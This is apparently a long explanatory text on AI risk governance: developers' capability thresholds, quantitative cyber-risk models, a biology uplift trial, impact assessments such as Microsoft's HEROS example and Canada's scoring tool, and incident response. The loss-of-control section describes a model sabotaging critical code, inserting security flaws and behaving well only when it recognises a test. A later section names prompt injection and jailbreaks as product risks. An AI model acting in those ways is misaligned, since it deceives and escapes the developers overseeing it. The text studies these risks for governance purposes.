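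After adding mitigations, Microsoft assesses the model again, and the risk level must be low or medium. The company says it will pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough. Otherwise, executives make the final decision after receiving a recommendation with arguments that the risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that the safeguards allow a safe release.

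The levels depend heavily on the phrase "meaningful uplift", meaning a real increase in what someone can do, which Microsoft does not quantify. The company argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the science is young. With such thresholds, however, two careful assessors could choose different levels from the same results. Microsoft has not yet set any thresholds for loss of control or harmful manipulation.

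### From a cyberattack to a test and a threshold

Suppose the harm is a criminal group locking a small company's computers and demanding money. The group has to find a way in, run its own program, reach the important files, lock them and get paid. The developer asks which of these steps stops such groups most often. If the groups are experienced at demanding money but rarely find new software flaws, finding flaws is the bottleneck, and a model that helped with it could greatly increase the number of victims.

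The choice of test depends on the bottleneck. BountyBench gives better evidence of whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in real software than a multiple-choice quiz about computer security would. It contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, and the model has to detect, exploit or patch them. For a fair test, the developer would give the model the kinds of tools the criminals could obtain.

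The type of attacker helps set the threshold. Under Microsoft's levels, a model is high-risk if it gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, such as by discovering chains of previously unknown flaws. A model that can only explain public flaws is at a lower level.

The chain also shows where safeguards could work. The developer can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious accounts and limit the strongest version to trusted users. Other safeguards are outside the developer's control. Software makers can repair flaws, and the small company can keep backups, which give it less reason to pay even if every earlier step succeeds.

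OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind in August 2026. After a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Under this cautious rule, the test results did not have to prove that Astra had reached the threshold. The rule matters most when a model does so well on the available tests that they no longer show where its limits are.

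### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do differently

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. A misaligned system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Unlike Microsoft and OpenAI, Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

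The companies also measure added danger against different baselines. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools available now. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model could replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need if the best AI available were from 2023. If the baseline moves as new tools are released, several companies could release equally dangerous models, each adding little to what the others offer, while the total danger grows. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is limited.

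Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis from GovAI, recounts that the original policy committed the company to stop development and deployment if it could not implement adequate mitigations in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argues that if one company paused while less careful rivals continued, the world could become less safe. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Microsoft's promise to pause has no condition about competitors. Anthropic's argument has merit, but its commitment is now weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company has the strongest commercial reason to continue.

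Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "high" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the "critical" level needs them during development too. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the new framework shows how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU,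 and that the older one remains the foundation. Microsoft added manipulation and loss of control to its own list of risks in an update it also linked to new laws. Legislation has therefore started to influence which risks companies examine.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further mitigations, and now also sets Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. In a post about the framework, the company says it applies mitigations before a model reaches a critical level and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

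Thresholds can also change as models approach them. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, which is 9 × 9, or an 81-fold improvement. The July version clarifies that a model has not crossed the threshold if other factors slow research down as much as AI speeds it up. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions may well improve the definition, but they make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a model would have crossed the original threshold. Anthropic does publish each version and a list of changes, so readers can compare them.

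### Loss of control

In a loss-of-control chain, the model itself causes the harm, and no malicious person is necessary. In a February 2026 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic considers a model that AI companies or governments use heavily, for example to write critical code. Such a model could manipulate decisions or insert security flaws that make a later catastrophe more likely. It might do so because it pursues dangerous goals, either persistently or only in some situations, or because it makes an innocent mistake where the stakes are high.

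To commit sabotage, a model needs access to something important, a tendency to misuse that access, and the ability to do lasting damage before anyone notices. A developer can restrict the model's permissions, have people review its code, monitor its actions, and test whether it can hide what it is doing. If these safeguards fail, the developer needs an emergency plan, which is part of incident response.

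The tendency is especially hard to test because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among the limitations of its analysis. Anthropic builds its case from a series of claims that a reader can accept or reject separately. Two of these are that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A blog post about the report, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, notes that Anthropic worked out this threat model more formally than those for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons.

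In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Putting numbers on the chain

A capability threshold tells a developer when to act, but not how much a safeguard reduces the expected harm. Quantitative risk modelling tries to estimate that harm. For a type of cyberattack, the basic calculation is:

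Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

If an attack has four necessary steps, for example, the modeller calculates its probability of success by multiplying the probability of the first step by the probability of each later step, given that the attacker has completed the steps before it.

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year. Their chances of success at the four steps are 50%, 60%, 40% and 50%, so 6% of attempts succeed. That is 120 successful attacks, and at $200,000 each they cause $24 million of damage. Now suppose AI raises the third probability from 40% to 60% and lets each group make 30 attempts a year. The success rate rises to 9%, there are 270 successful attacks, and the damage reaches $54 million. The higher success rate and the extra attempts each multiply the expected harm by 1.5, so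 together they multiply it by 2.25.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain because criminals do not report their failed attacks and victims often do not disclose successful ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore proposes asking experts for estimates where data are missing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by powerful states. The project came mainly from SaferAI, which works on AI risk management.

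The researchers first estimated the annual economic damage attackers would cause without significant help from AI. They then considered attackers with unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with a future system that could reliably complete every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. At the time, the leading results were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated how an AI model's ability to solve harder benchmark tasks would change each part of the calculation. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, so for the other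 eight scenarios the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. It repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and calculated the total. This produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

With the AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The fall also occurred because these experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

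Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts only on ransomware attacks against small companies. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. The simulated results for the other scenarios may therefore be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

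### Missing paths and false precision

A chain covers only the routes that someone has thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle an entirely new kind of AI-enabled attack, which would need a different approach. They also chose scenarios partly because similar attacks had been common before, so their selection leans towards familiar crimes. Adding up the nine results would not give the total cyber risk from AI, because many types of attack are missing.

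Microsoft keeps searching for new risks through open-ended red teaming, research, incident monitoring and conversations with outside experts, and it considers improvements to its framework at least once a year. Its screening for general abilities may also flag a powerful model before anyone has worked out how people could misuse it. Anthropic's misalignment case includes the explicit claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", so Anthropic has to argue that its threat modelling is complete. These measures make a company more likely to notice a path to harm that it has missed, but none can show that it has found them all.

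A known path to harm can also stay open because the developer wrongly assumes that a safeguard covers it. Anthropic's threat model already included biological weapons, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company had gone eleven months without these filters on exchanges with contractors. A developer therefore has to check every route to the model before counting on a filter to block the path.

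The other main objection is that expert estimates look more precise than they are. Small errors compound when modellers multiply estimates together, so if an expert overestimates each of ten factors by 30%, the product is nearly 14 times too high. In the ransomware study, one expert's estimate of a factor with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard benchmark tasks. Rare disasters are also hard to estimate, and they can account for much of the expected harm.

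Murray and colleagues reply that numerical estimates make it clear exactly where experts disagree, whereas two people who both call a risk "high" may mean very different things. They point to nuclear power and aviation, where engineers refined quantitative methods over decades. Their model also avoids the main fault of DREAD, Microsoft's abandoned scoring scheme, because it uses quantities with clear meanings, such as attempts per year and dollars of damage. Someone with better data can replace one estimate and recalculate the total. This makes the method useful for finding the assumptions that matter most, but the totals are still too uncertain a basis for deciding whether an AI model is safe to release.

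### Testing one step with 153 novices

An experiment can sometimes replace an expert's guess in a threat model. One common threat model for biological weapons assumes that AI could teach laboratory skills to someone with little experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, most of them undergraduates, in a real laboratory.

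Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff judging the results did not know who had used AI.

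Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of significance. They also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

To get more information from so few successes, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success, left it unchanged or substantially increased it. If a modeller used this estimate for one step in a chain, the expected harm would have the same wide range even before accounting for uncertainty in the other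 steps.

The experiment was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Subject experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated success in both groups, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. The large benefit they expected did not appear, which is a good reason to be wary of expert estimates for other steps in a chain.

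The results also show why developers cannot infer real-world danger directly from benchmark scores. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but in the laboratory they often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

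The trial covers only part of the path to a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so the study cannot show whether AI would help someone acquire either. It also tested novices, while Microsoft and Anthropic have separate thresholds for AI that helps experts or well-funded teams. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models and more practised users could do better.

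For the thresholds that do concern people with basic scientific training, neither company says whether a 1.4-fold increase would count as "meaningful" or "significant" help. A developer that requires proof of danger could find the trial reassuring, but one that acts whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold would still have to consider a 2.6-fold increase. The models in the trial were at least six months old when the results appeared in February 2026.

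## What does a responsible AI impact assessment ask, and does it change what is built?

An impact assessment starts from an ordinary use of a system and the people it affects, so it can uncover harms that occur without an attacker or a catastrophe. Microsoft's version is easy to study because the company has published both its rules and its form. The second edition of its Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022) required an assessment of every AI system early in its development. It also told teams to get their reviewers' approval before development began, and required them to update the assessment at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new release stage. A team that starts this early has little to test, so most of its answers are predictions, but it can still change the design easily.

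The *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (Microsoft, 2022) is a form with five parts: project overview, intended uses, adverse impact, data requirements and summary of impact. In a guide to the form, Microsoft (2022) works through an imaginary product called HEROS, the Hospital Employee and Resource Optimization System. HEROS predicts how long each patient will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds and administrators can schedule nurses. Its developers trained it on one hospital's records of medical histories, types of surgery, lengths of stay and past staffing.

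### Project overview: what people might do with the system

The team first describes in plain language what it is building and why, and where and in which languages people will use it. It then lists every use it can think of, however outlandish, and sorts the list into three categories.

| Possible use of HEROS | Category |
|---|---|
| Hospital staff allocate beds to surgery patients | Intended |
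| Administrators schedule nurses' shifts | Intended |
| Staff refuse to treat patients because HEROS predicts a full hospital | Unsupported |
| Insurers refuse to pay for days beyond the predicted stay | Unsupported |
| Staff hack into HEROS to change nurses' shifts | Misuse |

An intended use is one the team designs and tests for. The team describes it by naming who uses the system, for what purpose, and where. An unsupported use is a foreseeable one that the team has not designed or tested for, or that it advises customers against. Misuse can be deliberate, such as hacking, or accidental.

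These categories sort uses by what the team intended rather than by how serious the harm could be. An insurer that refused to pay for long stays could hurt far more patients than a nurse who tampered with the rota. Yet the team completes the most detailed part of the form, which includes a table of the people affected, only for each intended use. It considers how misuse could affect each group, but need only list unsupported uses. A harmful use can therefore get the least analysis because the developer did not intend it.

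### Intended uses: who gains and who loses

For each intended use, the team explains how the system would solve a real problem and what evidence would show that it does. A system that judges people's emotions by whether they smile would fail this requirement, because a smile is not itself an emotion. Microsoft accepts many kinds of evidence, from experiments to marketing reports. For HEROS, an experiment comparing bed allocation with and without the system would be far more convincing than a report that hospitals want to buy such a system.

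The team then uses ten prompts to list the people with a stake in the system. *Direct stakeholders* include the people who operate, own, oversee or build the system, those it evaluates, and anyone who might abuse it. *Indirect stakeholders* do not engage with the system but may be affected by it. They include bystanders, patients' families, wider communities, and regulators or campaign groups.

In the guide, a member of the HEROS team points out that nurses and administrative staff will operate the system, and that patients are the people it makes predictions about. A colleague had suggested that patients were the end users. The team also separates patients with scheduled operations from emergency patients. HEROS may be less accurate for emergencies, because injuries and illnesses vary more and some patients arrive without a medical history. The staff who rely on its predictions may also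 be under more stress.

The team leaves out past patients because it has anonymised their records and believes the finished system cannot affect them. This is reasonable only if nobody can work out whose records they were.

For each remaining group, the team lists possible benefits and harms. A patient with a scheduled operation could arrange childcare more easily if she knew how long she would be away. But if HEROS allocated beds without anyone's approval, a wrong prediction could interrupt her recovery. The same could happen if a nurse treated an uncertain prediction as a firm discharge date.

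The form also covers fairness, the maturity of the technology, the difficulty of the task, the setting, and the role of people. It gives five options for the role of people, ranging from only responding to alerts to approving anything the system does before it acts. For HEROS, this choice determines whether a bad prediction leads directly to a patient being moved or only to a suggestion that she be moved.

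### Adverse impact and data requirements

In the third part, the team considers the system's limitations, predictable failures and misuse. Microsoft suggests thinking like a hacker, asking what a non-expert might wrongly assume, and imagining a very negative news story about the system. The team also describes the effect of errors in each direction. If HEROS overestimates a patient's stay, she may remain in hospital unnecessarily and put her job at risk, and if it underestimates the stay, she may leave before she has recovered. Finally, the team considers whether a failure would be more likely or more harmful for a marginalised group.

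The fourth part has only two questions: what data the system needs for its intended uses, and whether existing data meet that need. Records covering every kind of hospital stay may not represent scheduled surgery well. A model trained in British hospitals would need retraining before hospitals in another country used it.

### How one harm leads to a mitigation

In the last part, the team lists the harms it has found and matches them to the Standard's 17 goals, which cover areas such as human oversight, fairness and reliability. Each goal comes with requirements, so once a harm is matched to a goal, someone has to act on it. The team devises its own mitigation for any harm that no goal covers.

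One harm on the HEROS list concerns patients on low incomes, some of whom may have left hospital early in the past because they could not afford to stay. HEROS could learn this pattern and predict short stays for similar patients even when they are seriously ill, which could reduce their access to beds.

The team considers two fairness goals. One concerns differences in how well a system works for different groups, and the other concerns differences in what it allocates to them. The team chooses the second because HEROS allocates healthcare. It plans to evaluate the data and the system for low-income patients and to reconsider the design if it finds disparities in predicted stays or bed allocation.

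Suppose patients need five days to recover from an operation, but those on low incomes have usually left after three. If HEROS predicts three days for them and five for everyone else, its predictions match the records equally well for both groups. An accuracy test would show no problem, but the hospital would plan to empty the poorer patients' beds two days too soon. The team can find the problem only by comparing predicted stays or allocated beds between the two groups, and it needs evidence of medical need to judge which differences are unfair.

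The HEROS plan does not state how large a disparity would be acceptable. For the first fairness goal, Microsoft required teams to set criteria before release, including any minimum performance for every group and a maximum difference between groups. If the evidence did not support a use, the 2022 Standard required the team to stop presenting it to customers as an intended use, close the gap or discontinue the system. Missing other targets had milder consequences. For example, if people could not oversee the system well enough, the team had to agree with its reviewers on a plan for managing the gap until it could close it.

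### When a use counts as sensitive

The team also checks the uses and misuses on its list against three triggers for a Sensitive Use review. It reports the system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI if any of them could:

- affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, including access to credit, work, housing or healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine a person's human rights

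Microsoft's example of the second trigger is a workplace safety alarm, and its example of the third is computer vision in public places, which could restrict people's right to assemble. The HEROS team decides that all the system's uses are sensitive, including those the team does not support, so the review also covers the insurers. The medical practice's assistant would also qualify, since a mishandled message about chest pain could cause serious injury. Under the form's wording, a team reports such a use no matter how rare it expects the injury to be.

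Microsoft also keeps a list of Restricted Uses, which are subject to specific limits on development or deployment. None of HEROS's uses is on the list.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or other autonomous features. Nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those customer systems were in healthcare and life sciences. Over the same period, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

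The case counts show that the process reaches many products, but not how many of those products reviewers changed, delayed or turned down, which would be better evidence of the reviews' effect.

### Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health

Microsoft carried out a Sensitive Use review of Copilot Cowork because the agent can act on a user's behalf in office tasks such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified harmful content, inaccurate work, prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get round a model's safeguards) as main risks.

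The product team tested for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork can use only the data and functions its user can already access. It warns users of suspected prompt injection and labels its work as AI-assisted. Users must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless they gave permission in their original instructions. This exception makes the agent more convenient, but a user who has asked it to write and send a report may not see a mistake until colleagues have received it.

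Cowork also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics such as race. This rule protects employees who may not be using Cowork, even from a manager who is allowed to open the files.

Copilot Health lets people combine health questions with their medical records and data from wearable devices. The review identified two main risks: answers not based on credible sources, and answers that don't account for something the user has not mentioned. In Microsoft's example, a user asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, so a factually correct answer could still be unsafe for that person.

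Each risk led to specific features. The product team chose sources using a credibility framework from the US National Academy of Medicine and added answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. With the user's consent, Copilot Health asks follow-up questions about missing details. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, evaluated it for safety, clarity and tone. In May 2026 Microsoft opened Copilot Health to selected US adults, a group similar to the participants in its user research.

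In both cases, a named risk leads to a feature that users can see. The review's contribution is harder to judge. Clinicians might well have suggested follow-up questions without any formal process, and Microsoft does not separate the changes the review prompted from those the teams had already planned. Microsoft also reports that Cowork's tests showed better resistance to the main risks, but it gives no figures.

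Neither case includes data on how often people were harmed after release, so neither shows that the assessment reduced harm. Microsoft could test this by randomly assigning similar products to a full or a lighter review, then comparing their designs and the harms people later reported. It would have to look for harms in the same way in both groups, because a carefully reviewed product may also have better channels for complaints and so appear more harmful.

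### What Microsoft kept in 2026

The rebuilt Responsible AI Standard keeps Sensitive and Restricted Uses, as well as several central questions from the 2022 form. A new chapter covers teams that deploy AI applications from other companies. These teams must consider the intended uses, limitations and foreseeable misuse, evaluate the risks, and add mitigations where appropriate. They also record the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead, which is more explicit than the 2022 form's summary.

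The main change is that employees now answer a small set of factual questions about a generative AI product, and an automated process directs them to the relevant requirements. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), core requirements always apply, while others depend on the situation. One of the situational requirements is a policy on sensitive interactions, for AI that holds open-ended conversations and remembers its users. It requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour and sets boundaries against emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

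The 2022 form included a prompt about psychological injury, but a team building a companion chatbot had to think of emotional dependence itself. The new policy makes teams less likely to miss it. A short questionnaire also saves time on simple products, but one wrong answer at the start could send a risky product through an easier process. Microsoft has added quality checks on how teams categorise their products.

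It is unclear whether Microsoft teams still fill in the 2022 form itself. The form is still a useful example of the reasoning, but it is not a reliable description of the company's current paperwork.

### Canada turns the answers into a score

Microsoft's form produces a written account with no total score, so two reviewers could read the HEROS assessment and disagree about how worried to be. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire that gives each project a score and an impact level. The questionnaire applies to systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions such as whether someone receives a benefit.

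The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigations, worth up to 77. The risk points make up the *raw impact score*. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it gets a 15% deduction from its raw score. Otherwise, it gets no deduction at all. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

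| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Suppose two projects each have a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum. The first earns 61 mitigation points, or 79% of those available, so it gets no credit and stays at Level III. The second earns 62 points, just over 80%, so its score falls by 13.5 to 76.5. That is 45% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. One mitigation point therefore places two projects with the same raw score at different levels. The credit cannot lower a project by more than one level, because it removes at most 15 percentage points and each level spans about 25.

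Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at Levels II, III and IV must undergo peer review. The level also determines the type of review and the amount of human involvement in decisions. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publish the final results. They must also review and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

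A fixed score lets outsiders compare projects and stops a department from deciding case by case how much scrutiny each project gets. But the Treasury Board still had to choose the points, and according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it did so by judging how significant each question was compared with the others. Questions about data are now worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact. A project that combines several sources of personal data can therefore score higher than one that uses little data but could do someone lasting harm.

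The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells officials to select the option with the lowest score if they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the project gets no credit for a safeguard that may not exist. But it has the opposite effect for questions about risk, where a team that has not investigated a danger can score lower than one that has investigated and found it.

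### A published assessment and its weak points

A real assessment shows how much depends on how carefully officials answer. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a model that sorts unemployment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. About 300,000 recalculations have arisen each year since 2013, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change a person's benefit. The department can then close the cases with no expected change, which gives officers more time for the others.

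The department used an older version of the questionnaire and reported a raw score of 30. Its 29 mitigation points earned no credit, and the project was at Level 1. That level required neither a peer review nor a notice to claimants, and it allowed decisions without direct human involvement.

Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 points. The department added only one point for each of five possible impacts, including those on people's rights, health and finances, because it rated them all as little or none. Yet it described a worst case in which the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person is entitled to a higher benefit. It reported that the model identifies unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time, but not how many people the model would leave underpaid. If one in ten of the claims marked as unchanged were wrong, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 errors, though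 some would be in the claimant's favour.

The department's staff check a random selection of the claims with no expected change, and officers recalculate a claim if the person asks about it. Claimants can also challenge a decision. But the last two safeguards rely on claimants noticing that something is wrong, and someone who doesn't know she was owed more has little reason to ask.

Other answers suggest that nobody read the assessment critically. The same paragraph about reducing the backlog appears as the answer to six questions, including why the effects on rights and on equality would be small. It describes the model's benefits and doesn't address either effect. The department also reported in the risk section that the system connects to other IT systems, but earned a point in the mitigation section for stating that the information is used in a closed system with no connections to any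 other.

*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions directly relevant to the underpaid claimant. Officials must rate the effect on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, and state whether any group would suffer the most significant negative effects. They must also describe how they tested the system on people with different characteristics, or explain why they did not. These questions make gaps easier to see, but an official can still answer them by pasting in the wrong paragraph.

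### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025) offers guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI, whereas Microsoft wrote its form for its own products and Canada wrote its questionnaire for federal decisions. ISO says the standard is meant to help organisations identify, evaluate and document an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society throughout the system's life.

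Much of the standard resembles Microsoft's form, covering intended and unintended uses, data, the setting, the people affected, benefits and harms, failures and foreseeable misuse. An annex contains a sample template. The standard adds more guidance on running the process, including when to carry out an assessment, who is responsible, how to approve the result and how to monitor it afterwards. It also includes a section on setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and annexes on classifying harms and combining the assessment with other types.

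An organisation that has already assessed a product's privacy could use this advice to avoid repeating that work. A common structure would also make assessments from different suppliers easier to compare. But a company could still complete every heading of the template as carelessly as the Canadian department did.

### Can a team assess itself?

*Assembling Accountability* (Moss et al., 2021) raises two concerns about algorithmic impact assessments: the people who build a system often assess it themselves, and the people it affects may have no part in the process. Both apply to the examples here. The HEROS team imagines what patients might want and fear, but no patient takes part. A team that wants to release its product also has a reason to rate the risks as small, even if everyone on it is honest.

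Independent review is the most direct remedy. Microsoft's sensitive cases go to the Office of Responsible AI, which, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, reports to the company's board of directors. Its reviewers therefore do not answer to the product team, but they still work for the company that wants to sell the product. Canada requires peer review from Level II upwards, but the department's own answers determine the level. The unemployment insurance project avoided outside review partly by rating its own impacts as low. Microsoft's 2022 process also relied on teams to recognise that their product needed a Sensitive Use review. Checking a random sample of products rated low-risk would show how often teams get this wrong.

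Sign-off makes a named person responsible, but Microsoft's form sets a weak minimum for it. The project's manager must verify that the assessment is complete, and each reviewer confirms that people with different expertise contributed. Neither has to confirm that the answers are correct. Approval is a stronger check when the reviewer can refuse it and knows the subject well enough to find mistakes.

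Consultation could bring in knowledge that the team lacks. A patient who had left hospital early because of the cost might have raised the HEROS problem immediately. Microsoft recommended, but did not require, that teams work with members of the groups at risk of worse service, and suggested a "community jury" as one method. The Copilot Health team involved members of the public after deciding to build the product, so the public could influence its design more easily than the decision to build it.

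In Canada's questionnaire, consultation earns at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A project can score nothing for consultation and still qualify for the 15% credit, because the other mitigations are worth 67 points, or 87% of the total. The unemployment insurance team consulted lawyers and other federal staff but nobody outside the federal government. Consulting claimants or their representatives might have prompted the team to ask how many people the model would leave underpaid.

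Publishing an assessment lets outsiders check it. Readers can see the repeated paragraph and contradictory answers in the Canadian assessment only because the department had to publish it. Microsoft's case studies are the company's own summaries, so readers cannot use them to check which harms a team dismissed or how strongly a reviewer objected. However, a team that expects critics to read its assessment may avoid writing down an embarrassing risk. Releasing the main findings and giving the full document to an independent reviewer would reduce that pressure. Some laws now require companies to assess the impact of certain systems.

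## How does an AI incident-response programme work?

An incident-response programme deals with the harms that threat modelling and impact assessment did not prevent. Most of its stages come from established security practice, which NIST describes in SP 800-61.

The 2012 edition of the guide described a four-phase cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Lessons from the last phase were used in the next round of preparation. Incidents were fairly rare then, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the cycle because incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months.

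The 2025 edition uses the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is separate from its AI framework. Govern, identify and protect cover preparation, while detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself. The edition recommends that organisations share lessons as soon as they learn them instead of waiting until recovery is over. It leaves out most of the detailed instructions because methods now change too quickly for a fixed document.

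The guide still defines an incident in terms of security, as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks the law, a security policy or a usage policy. When the medical practice's assistant offers a patient with chest pain an appointment next Thursday, no data leaks and the website keeps working. The practice therefore has to widen the definition before it can use the guide for its assistant.

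### One incident from start to finish

**Preparation.** Before launch, the practice should write down who takes charge of an incident, who may switch the assistant off and how to reach affected patients. Nelson and colleagues also suggest written procedures for the most common incidents, often as *playbooks*, which list the steps to take in a particular situation. Staff can practise these to find mistakes before a real incident.

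The medical practice also has to agree with its supplier on who does what. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe an imagined electricity company whose purchased AI assistant recommends an unsafe action. Diagnosis takes longer partly because it is unclear whether the company or its supplier is responsible. The practice could switch its own assistant off, but would probably need the supplier to examine the model.

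**Report or detection.** On Monday, a receptionist notices the chest-pain booking and reports it. A company may also learn of an incident from an automatic alarm, a complaint or an outside researcher. Security teams traditionally monitor things like network traffic and logins. In *Incident response for AI*, Microsoft adds signs specific to AI, such as unusual patterns in the answers, a rise in user reports and unexpected behaviour after an update. A company that does not watch for these may first hear of a problem on social media.

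In **triage**, someone checks that the report describes a real incident and estimates how severe and urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. The chest-pain report comes first because a delay could be fatal. The same kind of error can be trivial in another setting, so the person doing triage needs to know who is affected and how.

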